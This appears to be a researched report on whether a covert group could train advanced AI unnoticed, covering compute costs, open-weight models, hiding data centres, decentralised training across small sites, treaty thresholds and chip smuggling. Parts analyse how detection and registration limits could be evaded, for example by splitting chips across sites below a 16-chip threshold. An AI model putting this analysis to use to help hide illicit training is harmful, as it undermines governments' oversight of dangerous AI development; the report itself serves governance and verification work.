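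Later models may do well on benchmarks partly because their developers trained for the tests, or because test questions leaked into the training data. The author accepted these as important limitations. A critic commenting on the LessWrong version, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, thought 16 to 26 times was a reasonable or slightly high estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls, but that it overstated real catch-up progress. The author forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200 times.

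| Yearly fall in the compute required | Time to close a 160-fold gap | Growth in the largest runs meanwhile, at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.6 years | About 1,700-fold |
| 6 times | 2.8 years | About 95-fold |
| 16 times | 1.8 years | About 19-fold |
| 60 times | 1.2 years | About 7-fold |

The projection starts from the methods of mid-2025, when xAI released Grok 4. At the slowest rate in the table, the crossing comes in early 2030, and at the fastest, in autumn 2026. The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho's team studied pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, while the MIRI analysis also included the later stages that teach a model to reason. *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), also suggests that progress may be faster at reducing the computing power needed for existing capabilities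 than at creating new ones. A group that only wants to catch up should therefore expect a higher rate than one trying to go first.

### Catching up while the leaders move on

The last column of the table shows why reaching Grok 4's level is different from reaching the frontier. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model to a given level. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders also move ahead.

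One illustration has three kinds of developer: large investors, companies with substantial but smaller budgets, and individuals or small research groups. The large investors are the first to reach a new capability, X. As training gets cheaper, the companies reach X too, and eventually so do the individuals and small groups. By then the large investors may have reached a further capability, Y, that nobody else can afford.

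A given AI capability can become far cheaper to train within a few years, which gives more groups access to it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and a program called nanochat now produces a model of similar ability for $73. Byrnes roughly divides that 600-fold saving into cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), tuning of the software to the hardware (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold).

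However, if everyone has the same methods, a developer with a 160th of the leader's compute will still have a 160th of it however much those methods improve. Faster progress only lets the small developer copy a particular model sooner. Pilz and colleagues assume constant budgets and shared methods for simplicity. In practice, the leaders have widened the gap by increasing their spending much faster than others and keeping some discoveries to themselves. Growth in their training compute could slow, though, because longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase since 2018, and Epoch expects frontier runs to reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

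This pattern gives governments some warning, because a dangerous capability will usually appear first at a large company, perhaps a year or several years before a small covert group can train a model that has it. The warning is much less useful if the company doesn't notice the capability, and Pilz and colleagues think some capabilities may become apparent only after many people have used a model. The large companies' lead also doesn't remove the danger from a small group's later model. Stronger models may help defend against weaker ones, but a very capable protein predictor, for example, might not quickly find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one had helped design.

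Two exceptions favour small groups. Once performance on a task reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago for reading handwritten digits, extra compute helps the leaders little and everyone else catches up. Some specialised models also need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could supply in three days. Pilz and colleagues note that similar biological tools might help someone develop a weapon. A limit on large training runs would not stop such a project.

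### Starting from an open-weight model

A group that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to wait for training to get cheaper, because the developer has already paid to train it. Pilz and colleagues say that publishing a model's parameters spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly. The 1,000-chip group could, for instance, spend its 90 days training DeepSeek-V3 further, adding about as much compute as DeepSeek originally used.

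How much this helps depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in a 2024 study and at about three months on average in October 2025, using its index of combined benchmark scores. The lag shifts with every major release. The three-month figure may also understate it, for the same reasons that benchmarks may exaggerate efficiency gains. Even so, a lag of three months to a year is shorter than any of the waiting times in the table. The 160-fold gap therefore matters mainly to a group that insists on training its own model from scratch, or that can no longer get a recent open-weight model because developers have stopped releasing them.

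The authorities can study the same files, though, so a covert group's only hidden capabilities are the ones it adds. Teaching a model a narrow skill can take very little compute, but making it better than the leading closed models at most things is much harder, because the companies behind those models are working on that with thousands of times the budget.

Distillation, in which a smaller or weaker model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, is one way to add ability with little computing power. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. But distilling a closed model requires sending it many queries, which its owner can see. Anthropic reported that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. A group that distills a closed model therefore creates a pattern of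 queries that the owner can look for, and the resulting model mostly gains abilities that the stronger one already has.

### The cost of experiments and of running the model

The 90-day run in the example assumes the group already knows what to train and how. Real developers use most of their research compute to find this out. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with total research spending on compute at three companies. The final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, 12.3% of the $216 million that the Chinese company Z.ai spent over a year, and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

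If the 1,000-chip group worked in the same proportions, it would spend about $14 million to $68 million in total. Running the experiments on the same chips would add ten months to 2.3 years. Because they take longer, the experiments are a bigger problem for secrecy than the final run. At a 20% yearly risk of discovery, the group would have a 95% chance of staying hidden for the 90-day run alone, but only a 56% to 78% chance for the whole project.

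A follower might need fewer experimental runs, because it can learn what works from published papers, rumours and the behaviour of existing models. Knowing that something is possible also saves effort, as it did for the physicists at Livermore. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, as this would predict, but Z.ai, also a follower, spent in much the same proportions as OpenAI. Three companies are too few to settle the matter. All three were also developing several products at once, so a group with a single aim might need less computing power.

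Running the finished model also takes compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. If the group's chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, they could produce about 1.35 million tokens a second, enough in theory for some 27,000 copies each generating 50 tokens a second. A group that can train such a model can therefore run it on a large scale, while one that downloaded it and has only a few dozen chips might run several hundred copies.

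Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which shifts some of the computing they need from training to running. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though at a substantially higher running cost. A small group can therefore make up for some missing training by running its model for longer, but it can then run fewer copies and must keep its chips busy for as long as it wants results. Using more chips also draws more electricity in one place, unless the group spreads the work over several sites through decentralised training.

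### Could a new method make large compute unnecessary?

All these figures assume that advanced AI will keep coming from methods like today's. In *Foom and doom 1: brain in a box in a basement*, Byrnes (2025) expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in essentially every field. He argues that someone will instead find a method closer to the brain's, and that it will need so little compute that one gaming graphics card might be enough, even for training.

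The cortex, the outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes regards it as a single general-purpose learning algorithm that starts in a more or less random state. The instructions for building the whole brain must fit into the fairly small human genome, and people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a compact and very powerful learning algorithm exists, and that researchers haven't discovered it yet.

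Byrnes guesses that the new method would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2.5 × 10²¹. The 1,000-chip group could do that in under two hours, and a single H100 in about ten weeks. Byrnes thinks that once the method showed clear promise, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to train such a system.

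Estimates of the brain's own computation make the low figure more plausible. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and most of his methods gave values between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. Over 30 years, that range adds up to between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. A commenter on Byrnes's essay put a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about $200,000 worth of compute in 2025. The 1,000-chip group could do that much computation in nine days.

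Memory is a problem for the gaming card, however. Another commenter pointed out that the brain has around 100 trillion connections between neurons. At one byte each, they would fill 100 terabytes, which is too much for the combined memory of 1,000 H100s, let alone one gaming card. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how many parameters a connection corresponds to.

Researchers can estimate how much the brain computes without knowing what algorithm it uses. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have looked for that algorithm for decades, with billions of dollars in funding, and Byrnes admits that they haven't found it yet. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive as sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

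Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a group with little compute would make the discovery. The most valuable change they measured, from LSTMs to Transformers, helped much more in large runs than in small ones. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient in their smallest comparisons, and they estimate that it was 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017 and about 350 times at the scale of 2023. A researcher with only a few chips might test a method that would transform AI at full scale, see a modest improvement and drop it. A participant in the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* similarly argues that most of the good ideas of recent years would never have appeared if compute had not become cheap, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error that produced them.

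Byrnes draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same research. If a few ideas account for most of the progress in language models, researchers get close to a method's limit soon after they find it, and the next method might reach its limit just as fast. He expects the next method to depend much less on data and compute, so testing it would be quick and cheap. Measurements on language models can't refute this, since he is talking about a different method. They do show that the largest improvement on record most helped those who already had the most compute, and no comparable example supports his view yet.

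The Transformer's history gives Byrnes more support. Its inventors at Google trained the largest model in their 2017 paper on eight chips in three and a half days, using about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could now do in less than a day. They had a large company's computers for their experiments and published the result for anyone to use. Byrnes expects the next method to emerge in much the same way, from researchers who build toy models and post their work online. In that case, a covert group would be more likely to copy the discovery than to make it, and governments could read about the method at the same time as the group did. But governments would have very little time to respond, because a project that needs only a few ordinary chips leaves almost no trace in purchases or power use.

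## Can the computing sites be hidden?

Unless someone finds a method that works on a few ordinary chips, a covert AI project must house, power and cool a lot of hardware. A site with 100,000 chips is practically impossible to hide from anyone who looks for it. A site with 1,000 is much harder to find, and one with 16 looks from outside like any other small business. Whether a project can stay hidden therefore depends largely on what a group can do with smaller sites, especially if it can link many of them together.

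### Power, heat and buildings

xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has 200,000 chips and a capacity of about 300 megawatts (MW), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That works out at 1.5 kilowatts (kW) a chip, including the chip's share of the cooling and everything else in the building. A portable electric heater uses about the same, and the comparison is nearly literal, because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat.

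| Chips | Continuous power | Roughly the same as | Training compute in 90 days, at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 kW | A busy restaurant | 5 × 10²² FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | A fairly large hospital | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Four Burj Khalifas at peak demand | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A group running 1,000 chips for 90 days would use about 3.2 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost some $320,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Plenty of factories and office blocks use that much, so the electricity company would have no reason to find the amount strange. It might notice, however, that a training run draws nearly the same power day and night in a building with hardly anyone in it. Most businesses use less power at night, and a hospital, which also runs all night, has patients and a full car park.

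Newer chips do more work for each watt. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents running on 946 MW, or 0.85 kW each before cooling. The 160,000 H100s that could match Grok 4's training run in 90 days would need 240 MW at the first Colossus's ratio. With newer hardware and normal cooling, the same compute would need perhaps 160 to 190 MW, but that saving doesn't make the site any easier to hide.

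A site of that size needs its own connection to the high-voltage grid. At Colossus, an existing substation could supply only 8 MW, so the city's utility added a second for about 150 MW and planned a third to double the supply. The utility publicly announced the amounts and marked the first two substations on a satellite picture. Nobody could have kept such a connection secret from the people who had to build it. But a 1.5 MW customer is routine for a utility, and a 24 kW customer may need no new equipment.

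The weight of deliveries also grows with the number of chips. Eight H100s usually go into one server weighing about 130 kg, so the servers for 1,000 chips weigh about 16 tonnes, or roughly one lorry load. The servers for 100,000 chips weigh about 1,600 tonnes, not counting racks, cables or cooling. Building a big site also takes a large crew a year or more.

### How outsiders find and measure data centres

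Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the organisation compiles its public database of large AI data centres. Its researchers usually begin with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or a rumour. If they know only the county, they search satellite images of it for freshly cleared land and buildings like ones they already know. They found Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

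Rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse, which can look similar from above. A warehouse of the same size has lorries and loading bays round its edges instead. In the United States, the owner of a data centre also normally needs an air quality permit for the generators, because diesel engines pollute. The application may include blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned, and many local governments put it online.

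The researchers then count the cooling equipment to estimate how much computing goes on inside:

power of the computers = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

power of the whole site = power of the computers × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the site's total power to the power of its computers. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for most others. Dividing the computers' power by the power each chip needs gives a rough number of chips.

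Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, based on seven cooling towers with two large fans each. This was almost exactly the figure in a permit. In other checks, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, although it had tuned its model on some of the same data. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the equipment can produce a much bigger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts (GW).

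Pictures can also show that a site does not match its owner's statements or permits. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company started removing the extra ones. However, Colossus was already famous, and critics living nearby wanted to know about its turbines. A covert site would not get this scrutiny until someone suspected it.

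### What the searchers miss

Epoch AI estimates that the 96 sites in its database, which total 15.1 GW of computing power, hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported a figure of 15% in November 2025, so a few researchers working mostly from public sources roughly tripled their coverage in about a year. They start with the biggest sites and work down. Most of the sites they haven't listed are not secret, since their owners, electricity suppliers and tax offices know about them.

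They acknowledge that their methods are weaker for sites under 100 MW, which together may hold a lot of computing power. The Federation's study also focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones can fit into ordinary commercial buildings with no distinctive equipment outside. Both groups also have trouble identifying sites whose cooling isn't visible from above. A 1,000-chip site is 30 to 70 times smaller than the sites for which these methods work well.

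Even a complete map of computing sites wouldn't show what happens inside them. AI companies rent much of their computing power, and the public often can't find out who uses a given building or how much of it they use. This makes company insiders working in secret harder to catch than a group operating from a hidden site.

The Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates shows how a large site can be visible without being recognisable. A satellite picture from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, but nothing that indicates a data centre. The developer, Khazna, announced the 100 MW project that October. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite pictures are good for following construction at a known address but poor for finding data centres whose location is unknown.

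Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they draw. The Federation's study accepts that cameras can't see indoors but defends using satellite pictures to check construction independently and estimate capacity roughly. The two sources hardly disagree about whether such pictures could help find a small covert site.

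Heat-sensing satellites may help find hidden sites. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can take thermal pictures with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, probably enough to show hot roofs and chillers. Such a picture could show whether a building is operating, which an ordinary photograph usually can't. But bakeries, laundries and cold stores give off heat too. If a country has 20,000 electricity customers that each use about 1.5 MW, and one of them is a covert AI site, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 200 false suspects. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a tip or a purchase record, to identify the AI site.

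Heat sometimes exposes a small site, even to people who aren't looking for computers. In May 2021 police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit after a drone picked up a lot of heat from it. They expected a cannabis farm but found about 100 Bitcoin mining machines running on stolen electricity.

### Bitcoin mining in China after the ban

Bitcoin mining is also the best measure of hidden computing on a large scale. Miners compete for new bitcoins by running specialised computers around the clock, and this hardware, like AI hardware, uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. China's government began closing the industry down in May and June 2021. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance tracks miners' locations using data from mining pools, through which miners combine their efforts. It estimated China's share of the world's mining at about 44%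 in May, zero in July and August, 22% in September, and still 21% in January 2022.

Nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a month. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many Chinese miners had never stopped, but had hidden their location at first and then grown more confident. The worldwide network used roughly 10 GW at the time, so the miners in China were probably using about 2 GW, the same amount of power that 1,300 sites with 1,000 AI chips each would use. They did this even though the Chinese government had banned mining and owned the electricity grid. Hashrate Index, an industry data service, still put China's share at about 14% in late 2025.

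The figures are uncertain because they come from a sample of pools and rely on internet addresses, which can give a false location in either direction. It's also unclear how much of the mining was hidden from the authorities. Local governments and power companies could make money from selling surplus electricity, so some officials may have known and done nothing, much as intelligence services watched the Khan network for years. And because the figures are national totals, they can't be used to tell how long individual sites lasted, since an industry can survive even if police regularly close sites down.

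A mining machine also works almost independently of other machines. It sends and receives very little data. If police seize one site, the others keep running, and the people at one site needn't know that the others exist. Traditional AI training has none of these advantages, because thousands of chips have to work together on one model. Decentralised training is an attempt to loosen that requirement.

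### How decentralised training works

In the simplest form of large-scale training, every group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different portion of the data. Each group calculates how the parameters should change, and the groups average their changes before continuing. Inside a data centre the averaging takes very little time. Over a typical home internet connection, each round of averaging would take about eight days for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

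In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, which lets sites exchange their changes much less often. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, then shares the total change with the others. The researchers found that sites could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the data they send by a factor of 500. Later methods also compress the changes by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest ones. A site can save whatever it leaves out and add it to the next exchange, so the information isn't lost.

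Because the copies drift apart between exchanges, averaging them wastes some of the work. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, so the group needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If that pattern continues, the extra compute required for *N* sites is

penalty = 1.5^(log₈ *N*)

which gives about 2.2 for 63 sites and 6 for 10,000. Epoch AI describes the larger figure as a naive extrapolation.

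Developers can also divide the model itself, so that each site holds only some of its layers and passes its results to the next. This allows computers with little memory to help train a large model, but the sites have to exchange data frequently.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two groups that might use these methods: large companies with several data centres, and communities of volunteers on the internet. The companies mainly want to get round local limits on electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run across about a dozen sites, and compares planned data centres with aluminium smelters that use 1.2 and 1.6 GW. Splitting up a project that large would not hide it. The volunteers' experiments are a better guide to what many small sites can do.

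### How large public decentralised runs have become

The largest such run with published details trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers reported the result in March 2026. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute, and the largest unpublished runs have probably taken more. At a single site, the 1,000-chip group could match Covenant-72B's training compute in two weeks.

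*Agora* (2026) describes a run with 330 contributors, most of whom used consumer graphics chips. In 40 days they trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and its progress stayed close to that of a comparison run at a single site. The run used 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. About 19 H100s could have done the same training in the same time. At that rate, replacing 1,000 H100s would take more than 17,000 contributors.

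In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports what he believes was the largest distributed training run over the open internet. The model has 100 billion parameters, more than Covenant-72B, but the developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run did not produce a finished model. It used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 700 times less than Covenant-72B. The run showed that 48 chips in five American data centres could together train parts of the model at around 65% of the speed they would reach in one place.

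Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It thinks large runs over the internet are technically feasible but doubts that their organisers will gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network is worth about $30 billion, and a similar investment in AI chips would be enough for a frontier run. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

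Public projects advertise for volunteers. A covert group can't do that without telling strangers what it is building, so it would have to own or control every site itself. The forecast for volunteer networks is therefore only indirect evidence about covert ones, which depend on one group's money rather than on thousands of volunteers.

Ordinary phones and laptops would be even less practical. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate from Plan A, a proposal for an American–Chinese agreement on AI, that one frontier run would need 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, or hundreds of millions of devices. The essay expresses doubt that even the Chinese government could enlist so many secretly. A run 160 times smaller might still need several million. Plan A does treat consumer devices as a future risk if production roughly doubles,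 which could happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

### Does splitting a project make it safer?

A group that split 1,000 chips into sets of 16 would need 63 sites, each using no more electricity than a restaurant. Splitting them would make the group's 90-day run less efficient, stretching it to about 200 days. Each site would also be another place where a landlord, burglar, electrician or fire inspector might walk in.

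If each site has an independent chance *s* of discovery each year, and finding one site leads investigators to the rest, the project's yearly chance of discovery is 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶³. To match a single site with a 20% yearly risk, each small site would need a yearly risk of about 0.35%. That may be achievable for a quiet room that nobody has a reason to visit, but it leaves little margin for bad luck. If the sites can't be traced to one another, the group is much better off, because it would lose only a little of its computing power with each discovery.

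Splitting a project across several sites therefore protects it best against satellites, power records and other detection methods that depend on a site's size. It protects the project much less against accidents and informants, because it involves more places and people.

### The 16-chip threshold

A rule that applies only to large sites gives developers a reason to use small ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which lasted until January 2025, required owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 H100 chips, or a site using 150 MW.

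In 2025 Aaron Scher and others at MIRI published a draft treaty with a far lower threshold. The treaty would make owners register any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a group of states led by the United States and China would monitor those chips. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². No country has adopted it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the registration limit is meant to be high enough that ordinary people would never break it by accident, but low enough to stop anyone from linking small, unregistered sets of chips to train a dangerous model.

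A single site just under the threshold would need nearly five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft treaty works well against sites operating alone. It also counts chips in different places as one cluster if their connection is faster than 25 gigabits a second or if they work together on the same task. The draft was written on the assumption that normal internet connections were too slow for training. Decentralised training weakens that assumption. The treaty already forbids it, but inspectors who found one small site might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

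According to Cruz, each participant in Covenant-72B had to provide eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which is about 18 H100-equivalents. Every site in this run, the largest public one, would have been slightly over the limit for unregistered sites.

### What Rahman found

Robi Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built a simulator to measure how seriously distributed training could weaken limits on AI training. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that a determined developer could exceed the training limits in existing and proposed rules by using sites too small to require registration, though the cost would rise steeply with the scale of the run.

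He admits that much of this is extrapolation. Some of the main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. The simulator applies them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to as many as 250 times the number of copies. Using a more cautious value for one of the penalties would cut the effective compute of some of the largest networks by about half. He considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

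Some assumptions favour the developer, which has all the training data it wants, up to two years to train, and sites that all finish each round of work together. The simulator also uses only published techniques, which probably favours the authorities because those techniques keep improving. Rahman had to make it more optimistic about the developer's prospects after Covenant-72B compressed its data far better than he had assumed. The result is most convincing for the lowest limit, because Covenant-72B had already reached about half of 10²⁴ FLOP in public, and much more speculative for matching a frontier model.

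He also rates the possible countermeasures. The ratings are his own judgements and assume that governments actually put the measures in place:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
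| Limit on the memory of unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Monitoring internet traffic works poorly because nearly all of it is encrypted and a site's share may not look unusual. Slowing everyone's connection would hurt private developers, but the public would probably not accept it. Of the measures he recommends, chip registries and whistleblower programmes rate highest against private groups, and neither depends on recognising a building.

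MIRI added the memory limit to the draft treaty because the original threshold counted only how fast the chips could calculate, and a decentralised run also depends on how large a model each site can hold. The limit is equal to the memory of 16 H100s. MIRI says it nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the developer to use five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, puts the increase in cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit makes evasion more expensive but doesn't prevent it, and the extra sites help investigators.

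Challenge inspections have a precedent in arms control. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities at short notice 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Finding one AI site might provide evidence about the others, but training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some of their sites, so he recommends inspecting the whole suspected network at once. Inspectors would also have to locate the sites themselves, since a covert group would not provide the lists of declared facilities that American and Russian inspectors worked from.

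## Can AI chips be bought or rented without a trace?

Inspectors who don't know where a covert site is may still be able to find out who bought its chips. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and they know who their direct customers are. But they often don't know where the chips are a year later, and hundreds of thousands of them have probably reached China in violation of American law.

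### Who makes AI chips

Production starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns. These cost well over $100 million each and need regular servicing, so ASML's engineers know where they are. A bill described in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* would require toolmakers to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

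The Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to avoid delays. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro build them into servers. China has its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs the chips and SMIC makes them, but these chips are scarcer and less powerful.

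A small group can't build an advanced chip factory. If it designed its own chip, it would need a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, to produce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer has official approval or other evidence overturns the presumption. Before that rule, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the foundry TSMC by concealing that it was the buyer. TSMC alerted the American government to a possible violation in October 2024.

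A group would therefore have to buy finished chips. The sale leaves a contract, a payment and a delivery record, and exports to many countries also need a licence. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so the buyer and seller may hold the only records.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that governments track the chips themselves rather than rely on searching for secret data centres. Training could be spread across many small sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 MW and would hardly stand out among the roughly 500 data centres that already have a capacity above 10 MW. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computation would need about a tenth of the power after five years.

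A search for data centres would also lead inspectors to many of the wrong buildings. Over 80% of the power data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, and some of the buildings hold government secrets. Inspectors would be looking for AI chips inside the buildings anyway, and all of those chips come from fewer than 20 factories, where a government could count them as they leave.

Scher and Thiergart had in mind a state trying to cheat on a treaty. They think watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where most companies obey the law. A covert group, like the cheating state, would be trying to avoid detection, but it lacks a state's resources. Since it can't make chips, it has to get them from someone who appears in the records. It might use ordinary gaming chips, which a registry of AI chips would miss, but Scher and Thiergart expect informants or intelligence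 services to notice anyone pooling those on a large scale.

### How many chips have been smuggled?

American export controls are the best test of how well anyone can track chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power and comparable to what xAI had at the time.

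Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first collected allegations of smuggling from indictments and press investigations. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. Few of the allegations have been tested in court, so Epoch AI lowered the figures to allow for exaggeration. It then raised them to account for undetected smuggling.

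Scaling up from detected cases matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of diverted computing power is detected, which would mean three undetected chips for every detected one. Its range is 10% to 80%, though a note in the same report gives 60% as the upper end. The researchers drew partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which they cite detection rates of 25% and 33%. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

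The other method estimates sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters counted between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. Its median estimate is 700,000 chips. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal trade and reach a buyer, so the two methods should give similar totals, and they roughly do. But the methods aren't fully independent, because some of the same deals appear in both sets of evidence.

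CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with a total implied stock of around 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, later extended the CNAS estimate to the end of 2025.

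| Estimate | H100-equivalents in 2024 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Same as CNAS | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The three estimates in the table are only partly independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number, and Epoch AI modelled the Chinese market largely as CNAS had. The estimates still differ partly because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were recent and powerful.

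### How the cases came to light

American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in servers to a company that sent them on to China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had stopped shipments to that company long before the indictment became public. According to the indictment, the company could not store or use most of what it ordered.

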